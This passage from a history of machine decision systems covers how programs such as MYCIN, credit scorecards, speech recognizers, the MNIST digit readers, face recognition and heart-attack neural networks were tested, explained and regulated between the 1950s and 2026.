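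Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested the program without the rest of the package on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, an amended version in 56% to 62%, and the clinicians in 65%. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. His figures are strong evidence against replacing a doctor with the program, but they do not rule out that doctors diagnose better when they have to fill in the form and compare their opinion with another.

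Few of the doctors in the 1986 trial seem to have minded that the system gave them probabilities rather than arguments. Of the 76 users who answered a questionnaire, 94.3% wanted the system to be more widely available. Their main complaint was the time it took to use when they were busy.

### MYCIN's blinded trial

At Stanford University, Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues designed MYCIN, a program that could give reasons for its advice. It recommended antibiotics for serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the microbe. Its builders wrote down specialists' knowledge as several hundred if-then rules instead of fitting weights to examples. Each rule had a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. The doctor answered questions at a terminal, and could ask why a question was relevant or how MYCIN had reached its advice. In response, MYCIN displayed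 the rules it had used.

It was hard to judge whether MYCIN was right, because a drug could kill the microbe and still have been a poor choice before anyone had identified the microbe. The team therefore asked experts to judge the advice. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in the MYCIN project's own book, describes two early studies of blood infections in which the experts approved of about 75% of MYCIN's advice. The experts knew the advice came from a computer and may have judged it more strictly as a result. The team also did not know what share of a human specialist's advice the same experts would have approved.

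Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, dealt with both problems. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, presented in random order and in a uniform format, without knowing that any came from a computer.

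| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 42.5% | 3 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 |

MYCIN's 65% was higher than the specialists' average of 55.5%, so a large part of the disapproval came from disagreement among experts. In one case that MYCIN "failed", four judges would have prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, and the other four wanted a second drug as well. MYCIN's score could be interpreted because the judges also rated human advice and didn't know which advice came from the program. Later studies of medical classifiers often copied both steps.

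But the trial had only ten cases. MYCIN beat the best specialist by just two ratings out of 80, and the eight ratings of each prescription were not independent of one another. The trial supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists when working from a written summary. It could not show whether patients would do better if their doctors used MYCIN.

The team intended to test MYCIN on the wards but never did, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the same book. They retired its knowledge of infectious diseases in 1978, a year before the results of the blinded trial appeared. The chapter attributes this to lessons about introducing such a program into clinical work. MYCIN ran on a large shared computer with no link to hospital records, so a doctor had to type in answers to dozens of questions about a patient whose details were already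 in the chart. Yu and colleagues also listed cost, legal implications and acceptability to doctors as open questions. Neither inaccuracy nor a lack of explanations seems to have kept MYCIN off the wards.

### What doctors asked for

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 doctors to rate 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions averaged highest, at 1.42, ahead of being portable and available at any time (1.14). The statement that it "should never make an incorrect diagnosis" came second to last, at −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was.

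The survey's questions do not support the conclusion, often drawn from it, that doctors care more about explanation than accuracy. The two statements about accuracy required perfect diagnosis and perfect treatment. The doctors rated no statement about whether a program should be as accurate as a specialist, or whether they would give up some accuracy for an explanation. They may have rated perfection low because they did not expect it from anyone.

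The sample was also unusual. Of the 146 doctors, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing. The other 61 were connected with Stanford, where 149 doctors were asked and 41% replied. Hardly any of the 146 had used the kind of machine they were describing, whereas the British doctors who asked for wider use of de Dombal's program had.

### Building a scorecard

Lenders had used the same arithmetic since the 1950s, when Fair, Isaac and Company began selling scorecards in California. To build one, a developer takes the application forms of past borrowers and separates the accounts into good and bad, for example by whether the borrower fell 90 days behind within two years. The developer then compares how often each answer occurs in the two groups. On one common scale, every 20 points double the odds that the borrower will repay:

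points = 20 × log₂(share of good accounts with the answer / share of bad accounts with the answer).

With invented figures, part of a scorecard might look like this.

| Answer on the form | Good accounts | Bad accounts | Ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years at address | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | −20 |
| 2 to 10 years | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | +6 |
| Over 10 years | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | +12 |
| Home telephone | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | +12 |
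| No home telephone | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | −40 |

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying ratios, so this is de Dombal's method applied to repayment instead of appendicitis. In practice, developers usually fit all the weights together by regression, so that information shared by two answers does not count twice, and then check the scorecard on held-out accounts.

The lender also has to choose a cutoff. Suppose 19 out of 20 applicants repay, so the starting odds of repayment are 19 to 1. An applicant with a telephone and a new address scores −8, which lowers the odds to about 14 to 1. If the lender earns $100 on a good account and loses $1,500 on a bad one, it needs odds of at least 15 to 1 to break even, so it turns this applicant down despite a 93% chance of repayment.

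A lender can use telephone ownership to predict repayment, without assuming that telephones make people repay, as long as people with telephones keep repaying more often than people without them. That can stop being true if nearly everyone gets a telephone, or if applicants learn which answers earn points and change what they write.

A lender also has a gap in its evidence that de Dombal did not have, because it never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A scorecard built only on accepted applicants may be wrong about the rest, so developers have to guess the missing outcomes or accept some applicants below the cutoff to see whether they repay.

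### The law asks for both

The US Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and extended it in 1976 to race, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds. The Federal Reserve's detailed rules for implementing the act, known as Regulation B, treat the accuracy of a scoring system and the reasons for a decision as separate matters.

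On accuracy, Regulation B defines a scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The developer must compare creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, build the system to serve the lender's legitimate business interests, validate it by accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically. Lenders do not need such a system to lend, but one that meets the definition may use an applicant's age as a predictor, as long as age does not count against people aged 62 or over. The definition does not require a plausible link between a predictor and repayment.

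A lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. It may not just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The reasons must be factors that the system actually scored. In an example from the official commentary on the regulation, a lender that refuses a loan partly because of the "age of automobile" must disclose that factor, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

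In *Credit Scoring Systems: A Critical Analysis* (1982), the marketing scholar Noel Capon attacked scorecards as "brute force empiricism". He argued that developers used any item that separated good accounts from bad, whether or not it had an understandable connection with paying debts, and so judged people by the groups they resembled. Some items, such as a postcode, could also stand in for race. Capon wanted lenders to use only items with an explanatory link to repayment, above all the applicant's own payment record.

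The industry replied that a scorecard exists to predict, not to explain. If lenders dropped items that predict repayment, they would reject more people who would have repaid and lend to more who would not. Loan officers had always considered jobs and addresses too, but they did so less consistently and left no formula that anyone could test.

Meehl's studies support the industry on accuracy, but no accuracy test could settle Capon's complaint that it is unfair to refuse someone a loan because of other people's behaviour. Later scores came somewhat closer to what he wanted, though probably for commercial reasons. The general-purpose score that Fair, Isaac introduced in 1989 used only credit-bureau records, mainly people's debts and payment histories.

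### How lenders work out the reasons

A scorecard produces a total, which the lender has to turn into a few reasons. The commentary on Regulation B accepts two methods. The lender can find the items on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or make the same comparison with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the cutoff is 95 points.

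| Item | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at address | 10 | 22 | 12 | 28 | 18 |
| Bank accounts | 15 | 25 | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Time in job | 20 | 24 | 4 | 30 | 10 |
| Telephone | 30 | 28 | −2 | 29 | −1 |
| Total | 75 | 99 | 24 | 127 | 52 |

The main reason for the refusal is time at address under the first method and bank accounts under the second. Both answers are legally acceptable, and both are correct, because the methods compare the applicant with different people. In each case the shortfalls add up exactly to the gap in total score, so the reasons accurately describe the arithmetic.

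The reasons are less useful as advice. Even if the applicant waited until their points for time at address matched the average for those who just passed, their total would rise only to 87, and the lender would still refuse them. The reasons also don't explain why a long stay at one address predicts repayment. They do let an applicant spot a mistake, such as a wrong address history, and they make it harder for a lender to hide an illegal reason.

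### Falcon

Detecting card fraud was an early use of neural networks in finance. In 1992 HNC Software, a San Diego company, introduced Falcon, which used a neural network to score card transactions for fraud risk. The network compared a purchase with the card's recent use, and banks sent the highest-scoring cases to investigators, who could telephone the cardholder.

Banks could more easily rely on a record of accuracy when they used neural networks to detect card fraud. Cardholders soon complain about purchases they did not make, so a bank learns within weeks how many frauds the network caught. A bank may also accept many false alarms if each one takes only a telephone call to resolve. If one purchase in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a network catches half of the frauds while flagging 0.5% of honest purchases, only about one alarm in eleven will be right. The legal requirements are also lighter,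 since Regulation B does not generally require a bank to give reasons for refusing to authorize a purchase at the till.

Falcon still supplied reason codes to show investigators where to look. A neural network has no table of points to read them from, because the effect of one input depends on the others. A simple way to find the reasons is to replace each input in turn with a typical value, run the network again, and report the inputs whose replacement changed the score most.

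Replacing one input at a time can miss the reasons for a score. A network might give a purchase 900 if it is unusually large, made abroad, or both, and 100 otherwise. For a large purchase abroad, replacing either the amount or the country alone leaves the score at 900, so the method identifies no reason, although the two inputs together add 800 points. Shapley values, a later method borrowed from game theory, replace the inputs in every possible order and average the changes, which gives each input 400 points. These points add up to the full difference, as they do on a scorecard, but the split is equal only because of the averaging rule. On a scorecard, each item has its own points whatever the rest of the form contains.

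Lenders can also restrict the network itself. In 2018 the credit bureau Equifax announced a network that it had constrained so that improving an input could never lower a person's score. The constraint makes the network somewhat less flexible but easier to follow. Critics of after-the-fact explanations have since argued that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly.

### Bank supervisors and model risk

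Regulation B protects applicants, but supervisors also had to protect banks from their own models. By 2011, banks used models to set prices and capital reserves as well as to approve loans. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, covered all these uses in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. The guidance relies on "effective challenge," meaning review by people who have the skill to criticize a model, no stake in its approval, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

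Under SR 11-7, a bank validates a model by checking that its design is sound, including the theory, data and choice of variables, by monitoring it in use, and by comparing its predictions with actual outcomes from a period that its developers did not use. The supervisors wrote that testing on a held-out sample of the development data was no substitute for this comparison. They also wanted banks to track when staff overrode the model. If the overrides consistently improve the results, the staff are acting on relevant facts that the model leaves out, and it probably needs rebuilding.

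SR 11-7 called for an explanation of a model as well as a good record, but only the bank's own experts had to be able to examine that explanation. A bank could satisfy its supervisors about a model and still have to give reasons to the people it had turned down for credit.

On April 17, 2026, the supervisors replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the comparison with real outcomes, but it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The new guidance lets banks decide when to review their models, instead of calling for a review of every model at least once a year. For some models, it also accepts measures of interpretability, or a comparison with other models, as more practical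 than assessing the theory.

The new guidance covers conventional machine learning but leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the supervisors considered too new and fast-changing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin introducing the guidance, announced a forthcoming request for information about banks' use of these systems. It also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models.

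Lenders must still give applicants reasons, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over Regulation B in 2011, has withdrawn some of its guidance on this duty. A 2022 CFPB circular said that a lender could not use an algorithm's complexity as an excuse for failing to give specific reasons. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, a consultancy's summary of the CFPB's position, explains that lenders were responsible even when another company supplied the model. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists a second withdrawn circular, on lenders' use of the sample forms for giving reasons.

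In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, effective July 21. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists the rule's three subjects, which do not include the notices that lenders send to rejected applicants. The largest change affects scoring items like the postcodes that worried Capon. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the CFPB removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that fell more heavily on a protected group. The law firm thought it unclear whether the courts would accept the bureau's reading of the act. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) argued that the rule would gut the bureau's enforcement of fair lending. Rejected applicants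 can still learn which items counted most, but they have less legal ground to object to the lender's use of them.

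## Blind competitions and machines that read mail and cheques, 1986 to 2003

In the early 1980s the US government paid for almost no research on speech recognition, because officials had stopped trusting the field's claims. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had written in 1969 that most people in the field behaved "not like scientists, but like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He complained that they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from the work. Lenders could at least compare a scorecard with how borrowers had later behaved, but an official judging a speech recognizer often had only a demonstration, with speakers and sentences the inventor had picked.

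Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the defence research agency DARPA, restored funding in 1986 by requiring all the laboratories to work on the same task with the same recordings, count errors the same way, and take tests on recordings they had not used before. The National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, would supply the test material and analyse the results. Researchers now call this the common task method. Splitting data into training and test sets was an old idea, but until then a system's inventor had usually held both sets.

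### The speech tests of March 1987

*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) set out the rules for the first round. Speakers read aloud sentences about managing naval resources, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. In the last week of February the bureau sent 100 test sentences to Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN, which had to report their results in March. Both had to count all 100 sentences, including any their systems failed to parse. Visitors to both laboratories also read 30 sentences each into the live systems, which recognized only three to five of them in half an hour.

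The usual measure in such tests is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words actually spoken.

Suppose someone says "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year", and the machine prints "She had a dark suit in greasy water all the year". It has substituted "a" for "your", deleted "wash" and inserted "the". That makes three errors in 11 words, an error rate of 27%. The machine got 9 of the 11 spoken words right, or 82%, but that figure ignores the insertion. A laboratory that reported only the percentage of words correct could improve its score by letting the machine print extra words.

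The test was only partly blind. BBN had composed the 2,200 sentences from which the bureau drew the test, and both laboratories had the whole list, so some of their grammars already fitted the test sentences. Pallett forbade the laboratories to tune their systems by repeatedly analysing the test recordings, but he let them reuse the recordings to compare grammars, algorithms and system designs. He conceded that such extensive reuse amounted to training on the test material and would limit its future value. The bureau responded by continuing to test, and Pallett reported that by early 1989 it had written uniform scoring software and supplied material for further rounds in October 1987, June 1988 and February 1989.

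Some researchers complained that the tests were like being back in first grade. But Orr and Kang point out that the scores let officials follow progress without relying on the engineers' own accounts. Laboratories that had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour on data they had set aside, and some laboratories joined the official tests without any DARPA money.

The scores also showed that the machines still made many errors. The lowest word error rate on radio and television news fell from 27% in a 1995 pilot to 13.5% in 1998. Yet *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clear speech read aloud in quiet. A funder could trust the programme's claim of steady improvement without believing that the machines were ready for use.

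The method also had a drawback for research. Church (2017) complained in *Emerging trends* that the literature was turning into a "giant leaderboard", with better and better numbers but less and less insight.

### Whose voices were on the disc

The best-known recordings from this period are TIMIT, named after Texas Instruments, which recorded them, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which transcribed them. Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues (1993), in *DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus CD-ROM*, report that 630 people each read ten sentences, producing 6,300 utterances and about five hours of speech. They put 462 speakers in the training set and 168 in the test set. The two sets shared no speakers, and no sentences except the two that everyone read to reveal their dialects.

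The disc included the test recordings and their transcriptions, so the test was blind only if researchers chose not to look at them. The documentation warned users not to train on the "training" portion of an earlier prototype disc, because the new division into training and test sets did not match the old one.

The speakers were mainly staff of Texas Instruments in Dallas. The company tried to recruit equally from eight dialect regions but found this impractical, and 70% of the speakers were men. It recorded a few people with foreign accents or severe speech or hearing abnormalities, then left them off the disc. According to *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on shared data in machine learning, 578 of the 630 speakers were white and 26 were Black. A recognizer that failed on all 26 Black speakers would lose only about four percentage points in overall accuracy.

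TIMIT's speakers all read aloud in a soundproofed booth, into a headset microphone. The dataset was built for studying the sounds of American English, and clean recordings of careful readers suited that purpose. But a low error rate on it is weak evidence of how well a machine would understand a caller with an accent on a bad telephone line. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognizers from five large companies and found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those companies had trained on other data, so TIMIT did not cause the gap, but an average over speakers like TIMIT's would have hidden it.

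### Digits from the Buffalo post office

Bell Labs, meanwhile, was training neural networks to read handwriting from real mail. The US Postal Service supplied about 10,000 zip code digits, written by many people with varying care, from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Denker, Gardner and colleagues explained in *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* that using real mail mattered because anyone with "friendly" writers could collect digits so clean that almost any method would do well.

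Their 1988 reader combined hand-designed steps with a small neural network. The hand-designed steps straightened each digit, thinned its strokes to a line and searched it for 49 features, such as the right-hand end of a horizontal stroke. The network then classified the result. The reader misread about 6% of the digits. When the engineers skipped the thinning and the feature search and fed images directly to the same kind of classifier, it made at least five times as many errors.

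People could not read all the digits either. In *Bell Labs and the ‘neural’ network, 1986–1996*, the historian Harry Law gives the group's estimate of the human error rate as 2.5%. He traces it to a private communication from two Bell Labs researchers, so it deserves less weight than a published experiment. It was still a useful standard for the machine, as human readers had been for Highleyman's characters in the 1960s. The machine made more than twice as many errors as a person, and no machine was likely to reach zero.

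A year later the group gave a network the images themselves, scaled to 16 by 16 pixels (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*). Its early layers passed small feature detectors across the whole image. Training also determined the weights of these detectors. Because each detector used the same weights at every position, the network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 separate weights to learn.

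Law presents the results as a fall in the error rate from 6% to 5% and then to 3.4%. The last figure needs correcting before it is compared with the others or with the human estimate, because the test set held 700 printed digits as well as 2,007 handwritten ones, and every error was on a handwritten digit. An error rate of 3.4% on all 2,707 digits is about 92 errors, or about 4.6% of the handwritten digits.

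Le Cun and colleagues also examined the errors and could explain most of them, although they could not explain the network itself. About half came from faults in segmentation, the step that cuts a zip code into single digits, and another quarter from wrong labels. Some of the remaining images were ambiguous to people too, and in a few cases the network had failed "for no discernible reason".

### What a misread letter costs

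The total cost of the operation matters more to a post office than the raw error rate. When a machine rejects a zip code, a clerk can read it, but a misread code sends the letter to the wrong city, which costs much more. The Bell Labs systems therefore had a reject option, similar to Chow's rule. The 1989 network accepted a digit only if its strongest output was high enough, its second strongest was low enough, and the gap between the two was wide enough.

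Denker and colleagues reported that when their 1988 digit reader rejected 14% of digits, it misread 1% of the rest. Those figures are for single digits, and a ZIP code has five. If we assume for simplicity that errors and rejections are independent from digit to digit, and that a clerk handles any letter with a rejected digit, the machine reads 0.86⁵, or 47%, of letters by itself and gets 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, of those wrong. With no rejections, it misreads 6% of digits and therefore 1 − 0.94⁵, or 27%, of letters.

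Law cites a 1992 estimate that processing a thousand letters by hand cost $40, or 4 cents each. Suppose a misread letter costs 50 cents, and ignore the price of the machine and the clerks' own mistakes.

| For 1,000 letters | Read by clerks | Misread by machine | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks read everything | 1,000 | 0 | $40.00 |
| Machine reads everything | 0 | 266 | $133.00 |
| Machine rejects 14% of digits | 530 | 23 | $32.70 |

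The machine saves a little money only because it has a reject option, which leaves more than half of the letters to clerks. Without that option, using the machine would be far worse than having none. If a misread letter cost more than about 82 cents, it would be cheaper to have clerks read everything than to run the machine at this threshold, though a stricter threshold might still save money.

Better classifiers needed fewer rejections. The 1989 network reached 1% error on handwritten digits by rejecting 9% of them. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic because Le Cun and colleagues, as they stated, chose the thresholds on the test set. A post office would have to set its thresholds in advance and then read new handwriting.

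### The people behind the reading machines

In 1993 a Bell Labs researcher, Craig Nohl, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the group's system could read about three-quarters of handwritten zip codes. The rest were written so sloppily that the system did not classify them, and a person sorted them instead. In the same decade the Postal Service opened remote encoding centres, where clerks typed in addresses from images that the machines had failed to read. There were 55 centres at the peak.

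Law argues that Bell Labs and the press hid the human work behind these machines, which made a low error rate seem to be the network's achievement alone. They compared the networks to brains and promised that the technology would free people from drudgery, but the machines depended on clerks to handle what they could not read. Contractors had also found the zip codes on the envelopes and separated the digits before the networks processed them.

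He is right about the publicity, but the technical papers disclosed more. They gave rejection rates beside error rates, credited the contractors and called segmentation a very hard task. A postal manager could have worked out from them, but not from newspaper reports, how many clerks to keep. A newspaper reader might reasonably have concluded that machines now read handwriting almost as well as people.

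Banks used the same arrangement for cheques. A cheque reader finds the amount, tries various ways of cutting it into characters, has a network score each piece, and picks the most plausible reading of the whole. If no reading is clearly better, it sends the cheque to an operator. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues wrote in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998) that banks considered a reader worth buying once it read half of all cheques with less than 1% error, leaving the other half to operators. Their reader was one of the first to meet that standard, and it was soon reading several million cheques a day.

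Nobody at the bank needed to know why the network read a mark as a 7. The bank could measure error and rejection rates on its own cheques, operators handled the doubtful cases, and customers charged the wrong amount had good reason to complain.

### Why MNIST mixed two groups of writers

In 1992 NIST released a much larger collection of handwritten digits. About 2,000 Census Bureau employees had written the training digits, and 500 high-school students had written the test digits, which were considerably harder to read. A classifier trained on the employees' digits and tested on the students' would do badly partly because it was a poor classifier and partly because it had never seen writing like the students', and no one could tell from the score how much each contributed.

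To compare methods, LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges mixed digits written by students and census staff to make MNIST, which became the most widely used test in the field. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructs how they did it. They put digits from half of the students in a new training set and digits from the other half in a new test set, then added digits from census staff until each set had 60,000. No writer was in both sets. They then cut the test set to 10,000 digits, perhaps because the computers of the day were slow, and the other 50,000 disappeared.

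Mixing the writers made MNIST a fairer comparison of methods, but it removed a harder and more practical test. NIST's original division, intentionally or not, provided a form of external validation, because it measured how well a machine trained on one group's handwriting could read another's. An MNIST score measures only how well a machine reads the handwriting of new people from the same two groups. A bank whose customers wrote like neither group would still have to run its own test.

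### Do test sets wear out?

By 1999 a public list of MNIST results ranged from 12% error for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for a combination of networks. Hundreds of papers later reported results on the same 10,000 digits, which was far more reuse than Pallett had worried about with his 100 sentences.

To measure the damage, Yadav and Bottou rebuilt the 50,000 lost digits from NIST's originals. Nobody had been able to tune a classifier to these digits, so they could serve as a fresh test from the same source.

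| Classifier | Error on the official 10,000 | Error on the lost 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5, a 1990s network | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| VGG-11, a 2010s network | 0.37% | 0.53% |

All the classifiers did slightly worse on the new digits. LeNet-5's official score understated its error rate by about a quarter. But the classifiers' ranking barely changed, and the same one was best on both the old and new digits.

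When a test set is reused, rankings stay reliable longer than error rates because every classifier is tested on the same examples. If classifier A misreads 200 of 10,000 digits and B misreads 170, their 95% intervals overlap (roughly 1.7% to 2.3% and 1.4% to 2.0%), so the error rates alone don't clearly show that B is better. But if both fail on the same 160 digits, A alone fails on another 40, and B alone fails on another 10, the evidence for B is much stronger. If they were equally good, the chance of a split at least that favourable to B would be about 1 in 80,000, the same as getting 40 or more heads in 50 coin tosses. Yadav and Bottou calculated that the conclusion that B is better would still hold at 95% confidence if this were one of 4,500 such comparisons. By contrast, after only 50 experiments, the interval for A's error rate would widen to between 1.5% and 2.5%.

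Benjamin Recht and colleagues had already tried something similar with ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. In 2019 they gathered 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, far more than on MNIST. The classifiers stayed in nearly the same order, and the best ones lost somewhat less than the others. This is evidence against overuse of the old test set as the cause, because the classifiers with the highest scores had presumably gained the most from it and so should have lost the most.

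Recht and colleagues suspected that their photographs were slightly harder to classify. When they selected only the photographs with the most agreement among human labellers, accuracy returned to about its old level. Logan Engstrom and colleagues later found that noise in the labellers' votes had made the new set harder than intended, and estimated that this accounted for about 8 of the 12 percentage points lost in a typical comparison.

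Both studies suggest that years of reusing the same test sets did limited harm, at least for choosing between classifiers. A small change in the source of the examples did more harm. Yadav and Bottou drew the same conclusion, and it fits the poor results of Bledsoe and Browning's method on Highleyman's characters.

### Face recognition on the street

Face recognition showed the public more plainly how testing a system differs from using it. From 1993 the US government ran blind tests of face recognition much like those for speech, and scores improved quickly. NIST later compared the best systems when set to let through one impostor in 1,000. They failed to recognize the right person 54% of the time in 1997 and 20% of the time in 2002.

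Police and airports began using face recognition before these results came out. In the summer of 2001, police in Tampa, Florida, connected a face recognition system to cameras in the nightlife district of Ybor City to look for people whose photographs were in a database. Jay Stanley and Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained the police logs and published their findings in *Drawing a Blank* (2002). On four days in July, the system raised 14 alarms, all of them false. In two of them, the passer-by and the person in the photograph were of different sexes. The logs recorded no correct matches, and police stopped using the system in August. They later tried it again, but abandoned it in 2003 without having made an arrest.

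The Tampa figures show that the alarms were worthless, but not how many wanted people the system missed, because nobody knew whether any had walked past. Logan airport in Boston ran a better experiment in early 2002. Employees whose photographs were in the database walked through security checkpoints, so the testers knew when the system should raise an alarm. According to the airport's own analysis, which the ACLU obtained, two companies' systems caught the volunteers 153 times and missed them 96 times, a sensitivity of 61%. Results were worse in a four-week trial at Palm Beach airport that year, with 455 matches in 958 attempts (47%) and 1,081 false alarms.

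The vendors' test scores were correct, but they mostly came from people who faced the camera in good light and wanted to be recognized. Those conditions are more typical of controlling entry to a building than of watching a street. The government's *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002*, published after these trials, measured the difference. With a false-accept rate of 1%, the best systems confirmed people's identities 90% of the time indoors but only about 50% outdoors. Searching for a face on a list was harder still. With false alarms for 1% of the people who were not on the list, the best system found 77% of the people on a list of 25 and 56% of those on a list of 3,000.

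Even a 1% false alarm rate would be hard to manage at an airport. With 30,000 passengers a day, it would produce 300 false alarms, and on nearly every day there would be no real suspect to find. A postal clerk could usually read an envelope the machine had rejected, and the letter still arrived. But a guard checking these alarms would spend months dismissing innocent people, and would probably dismiss the one real suspect too.

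## Neural networks for heart attacks and pneumonia, 1990 to 2015

Emergency departments see many people with chest pain, but few are having a heart attack. Sending home one who is can be fatal, so doctors admit many people who turn out to have nothing seriously wrong with their hearts. From about 1990, researchers tried to sort these patients with small neural networks. A clerk could spot a machine's misreading by looking at the envelope, but a doctor has no such quick way to check a network's diagnosis.

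### Inside a small network

The networks most common in medicine had three layers. The first holds the inputs, which are facts about the patient such as age or blood pressure, each scaled to a number between 0 and 1. Each unit in the second, "hidden" layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

hidden unit = s(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

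The output unit combines the values of the hidden units in the same way to estimate the probability of a heart attack. Dybowski and Gant explain in *Clinical Applications of Artificial Neural Networks* that each hidden unit defines a flat boundary through the space of possible patients, and the output unit blends these boundaries into regions for each diagnosis. Without the hidden layer, the network would be an ordinary logistic regression with one weight per fact, like a credit scorecard.

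Because of the hidden layer, the weights cannot be read as reasons. The effect of a weight on a hidden unit depends on the patient's other inputs. Suppose that asthma adds 2 to the total in one hidden unit. For a patient whose total is otherwise −1, the unit's value rises from 0.27 to 0.73. For a patient whose total is already 4, it rises only from 0.982 to 0.998, about a thirtieth as much. Asthma also feeds into all the other hidden units, some of which may raise the final estimate while others lower it.

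### Baxt's three studies

William Baxt, an emergency physician in San Diego, trained a network to recognize heart attacks. In *Use of an Artificial Neural Network for Data Analysis in Clinical Decision-Making* (Baxt, 1990), he used the records of 356 patients with chest pain, 120 of whom had had a heart attack. He trained the network on a random half of each group and tested it on the rest. It correctly identified 92% of the patients with heart attacks and 96% of those without. When he left out everyone whose electrocardiogram showed a heart attack, it found 80% of the remaining heart attacks.

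The test half contained only 60 heart attacks, so the 95% interval for the 92% detection rate runs from roughly 82% to 97%. Heart attacks were also unusually common in these records, at 34% of patients. At that rate, about 92% of the network's alarms would be right, but the share would be much lower in an ordinary emergency department.

Baxt's second study, published in 1991, was a prospective, blinded comparison of the network with the physicians who saw 331 consecutive patients. *Prospective validation of artificial neural network trained to identify acute myocardial infarction* (Baxt and Skora, 1996) repeated the comparison on 1,070 patients at a Californian teaching hospital. The physicians recorded whether they thought each patient had had a heart attack, and the network made its own diagnosis from the facts they had collected.

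| Study | Patients tested | Network: sensitivity, specificity | Physicians: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 178 | 92%, 96% | not compared |
| 1991 | 331 | 97.2%, 96.2% | 77.7%, 84.7% |
| 1996 | 1,070 | 96.0%, 96.0% | 73.3%, 81.1% |

The percentages for 1996 correspond to about 75 heart attacks, of which the network missed 3 and the physicians missed 20. The network raised about 40 false alarms and the physicians raised 188, so 64% of the network's alarms were correct, compared with 23% of the physicians' alarms.

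The network did better on both measures, so a different choice of threshold can't explain its lead. It also didn't have better information, since the physicians had gathered its inputs. The studies are good evidence that those inputs contained useful information the physicians didn't extract.

These results are much weaker evidence that the network would have saved lives. The physicians' opinion about the diagnosis was not a decision to send somebody home. A doctor who thinks a heart attack unlikely will often still admit the patient for observation, so the 20 missed diagnoses may have led to few wrong discharges, or none. The studies also did not test what physicians would do if they saw the network's answer.

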